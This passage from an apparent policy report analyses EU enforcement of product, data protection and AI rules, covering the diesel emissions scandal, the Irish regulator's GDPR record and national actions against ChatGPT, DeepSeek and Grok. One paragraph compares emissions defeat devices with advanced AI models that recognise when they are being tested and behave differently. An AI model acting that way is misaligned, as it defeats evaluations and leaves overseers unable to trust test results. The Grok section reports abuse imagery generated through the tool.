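Authorities may neglect hiring tools because businesses, rather than consumers, buy them. Orgalim, an association of European technology manufacturers, wants minimum criteria for checks so that authorities carry out more of them. According to Ashton, it also argues that national authorities focus on consumer products and neglect those that businesses buy. Orgalim's members have an interest in seeing their cheaper competitors inspected, but the claim is plausible, since consumers complain and alerts about toys make the news. Most of the sensitive uses in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and exams, involve software that a company or public body buys, so authorities that keep their current priorities would inspect it last.

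### A reform that came before its evaluation

The Market Surveillance Regulation has never had a full evaluation to guide its reform. A report by the European Commission (2025) dealt mainly with Article 4, which requires certain products to have a responsible company inside the EU. It used data from July 2021 to the end of 2023, and the Commission wrote that it was "not a full evaluation". The Commission then planned to propose a new law in the third quarter of 2026 and finish evaluating the old one in the fourth. Ashton calls the review an immediate response to political considerations, chiefly the large number of cheap parcels arriving from outside the EU.

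The main proposal for reducing divergence is to move some market surveillance from national authorities to the EU. France called for an EU market surveillance authority in December 2025, and Orgalim and the employers' federation BusinessEurope support one, provided that it doesn't take over everything national authorities do. In September 2026, the Commission's draft included centralised enforcement, liability for online marketplaces and a fee to pay for market surveillance, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026). The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, proposed an EU Product Compliance Agency in October. It argued that Europe had largely harmonised its product requirements but that countries still differed considerably in how they apply and enforce them. Its members sell testing and certification, so they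 would have a stake in such an agency's work.

According to Ashton's summary, the European Economic and Social Committee blames the problems on enforcement rather than the rules. If so, a new law will help mainly if it provides inspectors and money. Any change would also matter for AI, because the AI Act relies on the Market Surveillance Regulation for its inspectors' basic powers. A stronger EU role in product inspections could extend to AI systems unless lawmakers exempt them.

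The reform also covers technical standards, whose lateness was one reason for postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules. On 7 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation that it expects to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The regulation would let companies use interim documents to show compliance while the full standard is being prepared. It also clarifies when the Commission may adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications", as a fallback. Either would give 27 authorities the same criteria sooner. But Parliament and the Council still have to agree, and the high-risk rules for hiring and credit scoring begin in December 2027.

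### How diesel cars passed their tests

To sell a new type of car in the EU, a manufacturer needs a "type approval", a national authority's certificate that the vehicle meets the technical rules. The manufacturer can choose which country to apply in, and the approval is valid in all the others. At the time of the scandal, manufacturers paid the organisations that did much of the testing, and only the authority that had granted an approval could withdraw it.

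EU limits on nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs, allowed a diesel car to emit 180 milligrams per kilometre under the Euro 5 standard and 80 under its successor, Euro 6. But the official test took place in a laboratory and followed a fixed driving pattern of about 20 minutes, which a car's software could recognise. EU law banned "defeat devices", meaning parts or software that weaken the emission controls in normal driving, unless they were necessary to protect the engine from damage.

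There were plenty of warnings. In 2011 the Commission's own Joint Research Centre published on-road measurements showing that diesel cars far exceeded the limits. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that a sample of Euro 6 diesels emitted about seven times the limit on average. It had also commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to drive diesel cars around the United States with measuring equipment on board, and the two Volkswagens far exceeded the American limit. American regulators pressed Volkswagen for an explanation. In September 2015 they accused the company publicly, and it admitted installing the software in about 11 million cars worldwide, about 8.5 million of them in Europe.

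So the fraud mostly affected Europe, and European authorities didn't uncover it.

### What the home authorities did next

Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, moved quickly once the Americans had acted. In October 2015 it ordered Volkswagen to recall 2.4 million cars in Germany. This suggests that the regulator was not simply captured, even though the German state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of Volkswagen's voting shares. When Volkswagen agreed to an American settlement worth up to $14.7 billion in June 2016, the European authorities that had approved its cars had still not used their powers to penalise it, though German prosecutors fined the company €1 billion in 2018.

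In 2016 Italy's competition authority fined Volkswagen €5 million under consumer law. That same year Germany's KBA told Italy it had found that the emission controls in some Fiat models weakened after about 22 minutes, which was suspicious because the official test was slightly shorter. Italy's transport ministry, which had approved the cars, defended them as lawful. Germany couldn't withdraw an Italian approval, so it took the dispute to the Commission, which tried to mediate and then opened proceedings against Italy in May 2017. Each country found it easier to be strict about the other's cars, though the comparison is imperfect because different Italian bodies were applying different laws.

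The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry in December 2015. Its 2017 report found maladministration by both the Commission and member states. Before the scandal, no national authority had looked for defeat devices. Authorities relied on the standard laboratory test, although cars were publicly known to emit more on the road than in the laboratory. The Commission had treated enforcement as the member states' job and failed to follow up its own researchers' findings.

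In December 2016, fifteen months after Volkswagen's admission, the Commission opened infringement proceedings against seven states:

- The Czech Republic, Greece and Lithuania had not put adequate penalties for car makers into national law.
- Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and the UK had approved Volkswagen Group cars but had not applied the penalties they had. The Commission also accused Germany and the UK of withholding technical information from their national investigations.

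Luxembourg's case is hard to explain by economic interest in car factories alone, because the country has no large car maker to protect. But manufacturers chose to use its approval authority, and an authority that attracts applicants from abroad has its own reason not to be difficult. Admitting that it approved an illegal car is also embarrassing for an authority, wherever the factory is. Lack of capacity is a poor explanation too, at least for Germany, whose authority was among the best equipped in Europe.

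The proceedings were slow, and by early 2019 the Commission had not taken any of these states to the Court of Justice over the scandal, which fits the reluctance that Kelemen and Pavone describe. The Court eventually settled the central legal question in cases that began in national courts. In 2020 it held that car makers couldn't justify a defeat device merely by saying that it kept the engine from clogging or ageing. In 2022 it rejected software that kept emissions controls fully working only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius, because the software would weaken them for most of the year in much of Europe. The KBA had approved such software in Volkswagen's official repair. The limit in milligrams had been clear throughout, but an exception to it was vague enough that manufacturers and authorities could disagree about it for years.

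### The powers that vehicle law gained

The EU replaced the approval law with Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020. The Commission can now test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. It also assesses how national approval authorities work. An authority in one country can take measures against dangerous or non-compliant cars that another country approved, and the Commission decides disputes about those measures.

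The new law also requires each country to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered there in the previous year, and never fewer than five. That means about 70 tests for Germany, which registers almost three million new cars a year, and five for Luxembourg. At least a fifth of the required tests must cover emissions. These minimums are small, but they address inaction, which the safeguard procedure can't, because an authority that does nothing now breaks a rule that anyone can check. Separate legislation introduced emissions tests on real roads from 2017.

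### How far the comparison with AI holds

General-purpose models have no equivalent of type approval, so a provider can release one without anyone's permission, and no national authority has signed a certificate that it would later have to defend. Most Annex III systems don't need outside approval either, because providers assess their own systems. The closest parallel is AI in products such as medical devices, which may need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation authorised to assess certain high-risk products before sale. The diesel case is a fairly direct warning for these products, because the manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU.

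For a hiring tool, the danger is instead that no authority will examine it. Italy could protect Fiat for a time because other countries depended on Italy's approval. No country could protect a hiring tool in this way, because no authority has the lead, but no authority has a particular duty to examine the tool first either. Each may assume that the provider's own country will do it, since the documents and engineers are likely to be there, and the authority in that country may have a reason to leave the company alone.

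AI is harder to supervise than cars because compliance is harder to measure. A university team with portable equipment could expose Volkswagen because the law set a numerical limit that anyone could compare with the exhaust. The AI Act asks for an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. That wording is more like the exception for protecting the engine than the limit of 80 milligrams, and the Court did not make the scope of that exception reasonably clear until 2022. An outsider who tests a hiring tool may find something alarming but be unable to show that the tool breaks the Act, or that an authority was wrong to ignore the finding.

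Defeat devices have a fairly close counterpart in AI. Researchers have found that advanced models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently. Unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote on purpose, this tendency can arise in training without anyone intending it. In both cases, good results in a standard test are weak evidence, and the remedy for cars was to measure them in ordinary use. National authorities can do the same for a hiring tool by checking how it treats real applicants, but the AI Office is responsible for the underlying model.

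The Commission had central powers over general-purpose AI models from the start, whereas it gained similar powers over cars only after the diesel emissions scandal. It has much less power over systems that other companies build on those models. It can propose a joint investigation with national authorities, but it can't order a recall of another company's hiring tool on its own initiative, and the AI Act sets no minimum number of systems that a country must test.

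## Data protection enforcement under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. It puts one national authority in charge of a cross-border case, whereas product inspectors each police their own market. For Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and many other technology companies with European headquarters in Ireland, that authority is the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC). Ireland depends on such companies for jobs and tax revenue, so the DPC's record, like the diesel scandal, is a test of whether economic interest makes an authority lenient.

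### How the one-stop shop works

The GDPR's system for cross-border cases is known as the one-stop shop. A case goes through these steps:

1. A person complains to any national authority, or an authority opens a case itself. The company's home authority takes the lead.
2. The lead authority investigates and shares relevant information with the other authorities concerned.
3. It sends them a draft decision, and they have four weeks to raise "relevant and reasoned" objections.
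4. If they object, it either revises the draft or refers the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit.
5. The Board issues a binding decision, and the lead authority must base its final decision on it.

In an emergency, any authority can also take measures on its own territory for up to three months and ask the Board to make them permanent.

Few cases reach the fifth step. According to the European Data Protection Board's annual report, *Clarity in action* (2026), authorities issued 572 final decisions through the one-stop shop in 2025, and the Board did not have to settle any disputes. The disputes that reached the Board in earlier years were mostly about the largest companies.

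### From complaint to fine: Facebook's advertising

A company needs a legal basis to use people's data. Facebook had relied on its users' consent, but in April 2018 it changed its terms of service and began to rely mostly on contract. It argued that users who accepted the terms had a contract for a personalised service, and that it couldn't deliver this service without personalised advertising. Users who refused the terms could delete their accounts.

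On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, an Austrian user complained that Facebook was forcing people to consent. A Belgian user made the same complaint about Instagram, which has the same owner, now called Meta. Austria's authority passed the Facebook complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) within five days, and the DPC opened its inquiry on 20 August, according to its final decision, *In the matter of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2023).

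The draft decision took more than three years. The privacy group noyb, whose founder Max Schrems was behind the complaint, published it in October 2021. The DPC proposed to fine Facebook between €28 million and €36 million for not telling users clearly how it used their data, according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook could face €36m GDPR fine from Ireland’s DPC* (2021). The upper figure was about 0.048% of the company's global revenue, while the GDPR allows fines of up to 4%, according to The Irish Times' *DPC seeking penalty of up to €36m against Facebook*.

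But in the draft, the DPC accepted that Facebook could, in principle, rely on contract. Schrems said in Vice's *Facebook might be able to bypass Europe’s GDPR* that "basically the DPC says Facebook can bypass the GDPR" as long as it was more open about doing so.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's (DPC) *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* reports that the other authorities agreed that Meta had not been transparent but wanted higher fines. Ten of the 47 authorities (Germany alone has more than a dozen) also objected to other parts of the drafts, mainly the reliance on contract. They argued that a social network can do what it has promised its users without personalised advertising. The DPC replied that such advertising was central to the bargain and referred the dispute to the Board.

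On 5 December 2022, the Board rejected many of the objections but agreed that Meta could not rely on contract for this advertising. It also added a finding, on a point the Italian authority had raised, that Meta had breached its duty to treat users fairly. The evidence included a poll in which at most 2.5% of 1,000 Facebook users had taken the request to accept the terms to be a contract.

On 31 December 2022 the DPC fined Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram, and gave it three months to comply. Before the Board intervened, the DPC had proposed €36 million and €23 million, according to Irish Legal News' *Facebook and Instagram fined €390m over GDPR breaches*, so the total rose more than sixfold.

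The dispute continued after the fines. The Board had also told the DPC to investigate how Meta used sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. The DPC refused and sued the Board for exceeding its powers, but the EU's General Court dismissed the case in January 2025. Meta tried another legal basis for its advertising, and Norway asked the Board to use its emergency procedure to have that stopped too, which it did in October 2023. Meta's own challenges to the Board's rulings were still before the court at the end of 2025.

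### How often the Board changed Irish drafts

Between 2020 and 2023 the European Data Protection Board ruled on eight disputed draft decisions from Ireland and only one from another country, a French draft about the hotel group Accor. The Irish cases concerned Twitter, TikTok and Meta's three main services, and the Board ordered changes to all eight drafts. The largest change came in the Board's *Binding Decision 1/2023* (2023), on Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had proposed no fine. The Board ordered it to impose one, and the DPC fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest GDPR fine up to then.

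The DPC's best-known defence is the size of its fines. It has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since 2018, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The eight disputed cases account for about €2.6 billion of that. Ireland would have imposed some of that amount anyway, but a good part of it resulted from other authorities' objections.

Ireland was likely to have the most disputes before the European Data Protection Board, even with an average regulator, because it leads on the most contentious companies. Its caseload doesn't explain why the Board kept making the outcome stricter.

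The DPC's more recent record is better. In 2024 it fined LinkedIn €310 million and Meta €251 million, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data Protection Commission issued fines of €652m in 2024*, and in 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million. The European Data Protection Board did not rule on any of these cases. The Board sees the absence of disputes in 2025 as progress in building consensus, but the DPC may instead have learned what the other authorities will accept and now write its draft decisions accordingly.

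### Fines by country

The Board's figures for 2025 show how differently authorities use the same power:

| Country | Number of fines | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 542 | €0.5 million | €865 |
| Germany | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,000 |
| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €140,000 |
| Italy | 190 | €15.0 million | €79,000 |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €133 million |
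| Netherlands | 4 | €1.2 million | €301,000 |
| Sweden | 3 | €23,350 | €7,800 |

The 30 countries in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) imposed a total of €1.16 billion in fines, though the text of the same report gives €1.15 billion. Ireland and France imposed almost 90% of that total.

Neither the total value of fines nor their number is a good measure of strictness. Ireland's total comes almost entirely from the TikTok fine. If the DPC had finished that case a few months later, its total for 2025 would have been €773,000, slightly less than Bulgaria's. A country can also reach a high number of fines by fining many small businesses a few hundred euros each. The Netherlands has more than three times Slovakia's population and issued four fines to Slovakia's 542, but that is not enough to show that Dutch enforcement is laxer. Authorities also count their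 work in different ways, and the Board has started a project to align their statistics.

About €475 million of the French total comes from two fines in September 2025, against Google and the fashion retailer Shein, over cookies and, in Google's case, advertisements in Gmail. Both companies have their European base in Ireland, but the French authority could act without waiting for the DPC because the rules it enforced come from an older directive on electronic privacy, which has no one-stop shop.

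### Staff, complaints and delay

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 70 people from data protection authorities in all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. A large majority said inadequate funding and staffing were a major obstacle to their work. Newer authorities and those in smaller countries were generally worse off. Many authorities struggled to hire technical experts, whom private companies pay better. Several interviewees said that authorities were mostly unprepared to supervise new technologies such as AI.

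People who work for the authorities gave a usefully specific account of how the shortage of money affects enforcement, although they have an obvious interest in saying that their authority needs more. The GDPR obliges authorities to handle every complaint, including petty ones, so complaints take up staff who might otherwise start investigations. Some interviewees said that their authority could not open any investigations on its own initiative.

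Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €29 million for the year. It was seeking a further €10 million, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025). The DPC pointed out that the European Commission had 270 staff and €55 million for the Digital Services Act alone. The comparison is fair within limits, but the DPC is better funded than many of its counterparts abroad.

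It has been the lead authority for 1,927 cross-border complaints since 2018 and has concluded 79% of them. In 2025 it received 315 and concluded 208, so the backlog grew. The company and the complainant reached an amicable resolution in 163 of those 208 cases. This can be the best result for the complainant, but it leaves no ruling that other companies would have to follow.

Large inquiries are even slower. In 2018 someone asked Meta for their personal information that its download tools didn't provide, and Meta refused. The DPC did not issue a preliminary draft decision until October 2025, and Meta went to court over the draft that December.

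### Why the Irish cases were slow and the drafts lenient

Scarce resources explain the delays fairly well, but not the size of the proposed fines. Proposing a fine of €210 million takes hardly more work than proposing one of €36 million, although the larger fine is more likely to end in an expensive court case.

National procedure adds to the delays and also affects the fines. In Ireland a court must confirm every fine before the state can collect it. In 2025 the DPC imposed €531 million in fines and collected €125,000, all from one fine on a Dublin education board. In Denmark the courts set the fines. A Danish district court fined the furniture company ILVA about €13,300 for keeping customers' data too long, basing the amount only on the company's own turnover. A higher court then referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled that the whole corporate group's turnover counted,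 and in 2025 the fine rose to about €200,700. A difference of that size can therefore come from how a judge interprets one word, without any deliberate leniency.

Critics usually suspect that the DPC delays cases to protect technology companies for economic reasons. Slowness alone is weak evidence of this, because some of its domestic cases are slow too. It took more than six years to produce even a draft decision on a ransomware attack at a hospital laboratory in Tullamore, a delay that benefited no foreign investor. For most of that time, its own investigators had already finished their reports. Some domestic cases do move faster. In August 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into the security of children's records at a Dublin hospital, and it announced its decision on 1 October 2026.

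The lenient drafts are better evidence, but they could also reflect a sincere disagreement about the law. The DPC openly defended its reading of the contract rule, and most of the 47 authorities didn't object, though some may have left the argument to others. Part of the increase in Meta's fines also came from breaches that the Board added. But on transparency, the authorities agreed about the breach and still found the proposed fine too low.

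The DPC showed that it is aware of Ireland's economic position in a letter asking for more funding. It complained of an "(unfair) narrative of recent years" and argued that its reputation supports "confidence in Ireland's regulatory environment". The DPC may have had investors in mind, but it was arguing for stricter and better-funded enforcement.

Economic interest may well have played a part, but it can't be the whole explanation. Ireland depended on these companies as much in 2025 as in 2021, but the DPC's fines became much larger. The most obvious change in between was that the Board overruled the DPC eight times. If that is why the fines grew, a country's economic stake matters less when other authorities can see a draft decision and object to it.

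### What the procedural regulation changes

Differences in national procedure have slowed the one-stop shop from the start, as McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* explains. The EU responded with Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which came into force on 1 January 2026. It covers only cross-border complaints and investigations that begin after 2 April 2027, according to Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*. The 53 cross-border inquiries the DPC had open at the end of 2025 will therefore continue under the old rules.

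The main changes are these:

- All authorities must use the same criteria to decide whether a complaint is admissible, and must pass it to the lead authority promptly.
- The lead authority normally has 15 months to investigate, with up to 12 more in the most complex cases. For comparison, Facebook's draft took 38 months.
- The lead authority must tell the others early on what it sees as the key issues, so that they can disagree before it has written a full draft.
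- Authorities can close a complaint early if the company has already stopped the violation, unless the complainant objects. Mondaq's *Looking forward to GDPR enforcement* counts this among the biggest changes.

The regulation addresses delay but does much less about leniency, which still falls to the Board to correct. It also provides no extra staff, so an authority with too few investigators may meet its deadlines by investigating less thoroughly or closing more cases early.

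### Why the AI Act is likely to fail differently

National supervision under the AI Act has no one-stop shop, so if Ireland's authorities were lenient towards a hiring tool, they would not have to send Germany's authorities a draft decision for comment. The AI Board only advises and coordinates, as Marcelin notes, so unlike the GDPR's Board, it can't overrule an authority in an individual case.

On the other hand, Germany wouldn't need a draft decision from Ireland under the AI Act. Its authority could examine the tool and take it off the German market. With Facebook, under the GDPR, it could only have taken temporary emergency measures. In this respect the AI Act is more like the cookie rules than the GDPR. Under the cookie rules, France's authority fined two companies €475 million while most other countries took no action against them. Two authorities could also examine the same tool and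 reach different conclusions.

Authorities will also find it easier to do nothing under the AI Act. Under the GDPR, some authority has to deal with each valid complaint. This overloads authorities, but it also meant that the DPC could not simply ignore the Austrian complaint. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account but doesn't have to give the person a decision. An authority with ten staff could use that freedom to concentrate on the most dangerous systems, or it could do very little for years without clearly breaking a rule.

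The single bottleneck that arose in Ireland is more likely to recur at the AI Office. National authorities can ask the Office to act, but they have no right to object to its draft decisions, and no board can overrule it.

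## How national regulators treated ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

The handling of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok is the closest thing so far to a test of how national authorities treat the same general-purpose AI product under one EU law. That law was mostly the GDPR, which applies when a company trains a model on personal data or stores what people type into a chatbot. The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, so data protection authorities can still act against a model's developer, even though only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties for models.

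Which authorities could act depended largely on whether and where the company had a European base. X, which offers Grok, has its European base in Ireland, so the Irish authority, the DPC, takes the lead under the one-stop shop. OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, and DeepSeek has none, so any authority could act against them on its own territory.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT

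OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a bug exposed some users' data. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened a case on its own initiative after press reports about the bug, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the decision that closed the case. On 30 March the Garante issued an emergency order temporarily banning OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there.

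The block lasted about four weeks. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban and instead ordered measures including a campaign in the Italian media about how ChatGPT used people's data. Before the service returned, OpenAI made its privacy policy easier to find and added a form that let people refuse to have their data used in training. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* describes the form as being for EU citizens, not only Italians. OpenAI also introduced an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which is otherwise sceptical about what European enforcement has achieved.

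Other authorities investigated but left the service running. Spain's authority, Poland's and several in the German states opened cases in 2023, and France's received at least five complaints. The European Data Protection Board set up a task force in April 2023 to coordinate their work, but its May 2024 report contained only "preliminary views". According to the Cross-Border Data Forum article, shortly after Italy fined OpenAI, a representative of another country's authority announced on a call that its decision was ready and would be published soon. As of March 2026, no authority except the Garante had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch.

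### The fine that a court annulled

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024 and announced the fine on 20 December. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called it the first GDPR fine for generative AI. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, had told people too little about its use of their data and had launched without age checks. It also faulted OpenAI for not reporting the March breach to the regulator and for not running the media campaign. It ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

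But by then OpenAI had a lead authority, Ireland's DPC. OpenAI had founded an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian emergency order, and the DPC recognised it as OpenAI's EU base on 15 February 2024. The Garante therefore sent the DPC the files on breaches it considered still in progress, and kept the files on breaches it considered over before that date.

The Court of Rome rejected this split and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. It had suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. The judgment (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026) relies on a 2019 European Data Protection Board opinion on companies that acquire an EU base during an investigation. Under that opinion, the case moves to the authority of the new base unless another authority has already taken a final decision. The court did not address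 whether OpenAI broke the law.

The Board had added that the question arises "mainly" with continuing breaches. The Garante read this as a limit on the rule, but the judge read it as a remark about which cases are most common. The judge also objected that the Garante's approach would require a court to examine the breaches in detail just to find out which authority was competent. Other authorities had already handed their ChatGPT files to Ireland.

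Lawyers disagree about whether Ireland can now pursue the alleged breaches. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) expects the DPC to take them up, because "the case file is not extinguished". *Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis for the European Law Blog, argues that Ireland's power comes from the company's Irish base and so can't cover conduct that ended before the base existed. If that is right, the ruling removed Italy's power to punish the launch without giving it to any other regulator. The second argument seems stronger for breaches that had ended by February 2024, but it is hard to treat training without a legal basis as ended if the company keeps using the resulting model.

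One judge in a court of first instance decided the case, so courts elsewhere can disagree, and according to the article, the question may need to go to the EU's Court of Justice. Until that court rules, a company under investigation in several countries has a good reason to open an EU office before any of the investigations ends, and it can choose the country.

Days earlier, a court in Luxembourg had annulled a €746 million GDPR fine against Amazon because the authority had not properly assessed fault and proportionality, though the court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law. In both cases, the authority lost because of how it had used its powers rather than what the company had done.

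### DeepSeek: one law and many responses

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and its app topped the download charts within days. The Garante asked the two companies behind the app what data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The app disappeared from the Italian app stores on 29 January, and the Garante issued its emergency order the next day.

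| Authority | Public action in 2025 | Legal basis | Direct effect on the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Emergency order restricting use of Italian users' data (30 January) | GDPR | Unavailable in Italian app stores |
| Berlin | Report of the app to Apple and Google as illegal content (27 June) | GDPR rules on sending data outside the EU, and the Digital Services Act's notice procedure | None unless the stores agreed to remove it |
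| Ireland | Request for information about Irish users' data (January) | GDPR | None |
| France | Announcement that it would question DeepSeek (January) | GDPR | None |
| Netherlands | Warning to users and an investigation (early 2025) | GDPR | None |

Berlin's data protection authority first asked DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending German users' data to China or to withdraw its app from German stores. DeepSeek did neither. The authority then reported the app to Apple and Google, probably because a German order would have been hard to enforce against a company in China. The Digital Services Act required Apple and Google to examine the report but left them to decide whether to remove the app.

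A dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek in parallel, according to *Establish, Then Escape?*. Even if all of them act, they are only about a quarter of Europe's 47 data protection authorities. The others are not necessarily lenient, since a small authority may reasonably leave a Chinese company to larger ones. But Italy banned the app while it remained available in neighbouring countries under the same law, and the ban was still in force in March 2026.

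The ban also does not stop Italian companies from using DeepSeek's models. The Garante's order concerns the data that DeepSeek itself collects, but DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a company can download a model and run it on its own computers without sending any data to China. Banning the app therefore does not address regulators' worry, reported in *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026), about companies that use open-source software without realising how much it relies on Chinese models.

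### Grok's training data

X began using the public posts of its European users to train Grok in May 2024. An Irish court heard that X did not offer them a way to object until several weeks later (Silicon UK, *Ireland Data Regulator Opens X Probe Over Grok AI Training*). In August, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order, which no lead authority had done before. X agreed to suspend the practice before the court had to rule (DPC, *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data*, 2024). In September, X made the commitment permanent and the DPC ended the case.

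X's August 2024 agreement not to train Grok on Europeans' public posts covered only the data in posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. Engadget's *X won't train Grok on EU users' public posts* reported it as a permanent end to such training. The agreement's limited scope may explain why Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened a new inquiry into training on public posts in April 2025.

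The privacy group noyb thought the DPC had avoided the main legal problems and complained to nine other authorities, according to Decision Marketing's *Musk bows to pressure to ditch ‘illegal’ AI training plan*. Those authorities could pass the complaints to the DPC or try emergency measures, but they couldn't take over the case.

The DPC had used a similar approach with Meta, without going to court. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train models on adults' public posts from Facebook and Instagram. Meta began the training in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better way to object, and technical measures such as removing identifying details. The Cross-Border Data Forum article counts this as a success, and the case shows that an authority can change how a company trains a model without fining it. But outsiders can't easily check what the authority conceded in such an agreement.

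The DPC still works this way. In November 2026, after a request from the DPC, X suspended training on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) attributes this report to Politico. On 4 December the DPC announced that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that users' AI agents could read, and had now promised not to. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) calls such training "not compliant with the GDPR" but does not name the companies.

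### Opinion 28/2024

During its dispute with X, the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI models. It wanted to settle, among other things, how far a model still processes personal data after training, according to the Law Society Gazette's *DPC welcomes end of AI action against X*. The Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024, and the DPC welcomed it as a step towards common rules across Europe (Data Protection Commission, 2024). The opinion gives authorities common tests but leaves them to decide most of the answers.

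The GDPR doesn't apply to a model itself if the model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To treat the model as anonymous, its maker must show that the chance of extracting people's data from it, or of getting such data by asking it questions, is insignificant. Each national authority judges this case by case, and the authorities had already disagreed about whether models contain personal data. A few months before the Board's opinion, Hamburg's authority had argued that large language models don't store any.

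The GDPR lets a company use data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest", needs the data for that purpose, and people's interests don't outweigh it. The European Data Protection Board accepted that this can justify training a model. Whether people's interests outweigh the company's depends partly on what they could reasonably expect when they posted something, and two authorities could easily weigh that differently.

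Suppose a company in Poland builds a hiring tool on a model that someone else trained unlawfully and that still contains personal data. The Board expects the Polish company to have checked appropriately how the model's maker obtained the data. How thorough the check must be depends on the risks, and the Polish authority would usually decide whether it was good enough. If the maker had truly anonymised the model first, the unlawful training would not affect its later use.

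The maker could face penalties ranging from a fine to an order to delete the training data or even the model. The Board left the choice to the authorities, who must choose a proportionate penalty. It did not analyse the GDPR's special rules on sensitive data, such as health records. The DPC was still discussing those rules, among other subjects, with companies in December 2026.

### Grok's sexualised images under three kinds of law

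In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that users generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. In January 2026, X first limited image generation on the platform to paying subscribers, then announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes. X made these changes amid public outrage and threats from several governments, before the DPC had opened an inquiry.

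- **Data protection:** The DPC opened a large-scale inquiry on 16 February 2026. It is examining whether X had a legal basis for processing the data of the people shown, built in protection from the start, and assessed the risks beforehand, as the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced. Because X has its base in Ireland, other authorities had little to do. Malta's republished the Irish announcement as IDPC's *Irish Data Protection Commission opens investigation into X* (2026). Italy's issued a formal warning to people who use Grok, ChatGPT and the "nudify" service Clothoff to make deepfakes, according to Garante Privacy (2026). A warning to users was something it could do without Ireland.
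- **Digital Services Act:** The Commission is investigating X as a very large platform, which must assess and reduce the risks of its service for society. Vergnolle points out that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one of them called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or closely related to it, so X should have assessed it. The investigation was still open in early December 2026.
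- **Criminal law:** French prosecutors are investigating X, and police searched its Paris offices in February 2026. The prosecutors suspect that Elon Musk encouraged the deepfake controversy to raise X's market value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle links to. Criminal law has no one-stop shop, so France did not have to wait for Dublin or Brussels, and its prosecutors can pursue individuals as well as companies.

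All three routes lead to X because it is large and easy to find. But *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) found that most sexual deepfakes are on small, often offshore websites. A search of 200 such sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. As with DeepSeek, any authority may act against a small site whose owner is hard to trace, but few will get an answer. The EU's new bans on sexual deepfake systems will have the same problem.

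### When a change spreads and when a product just disappears

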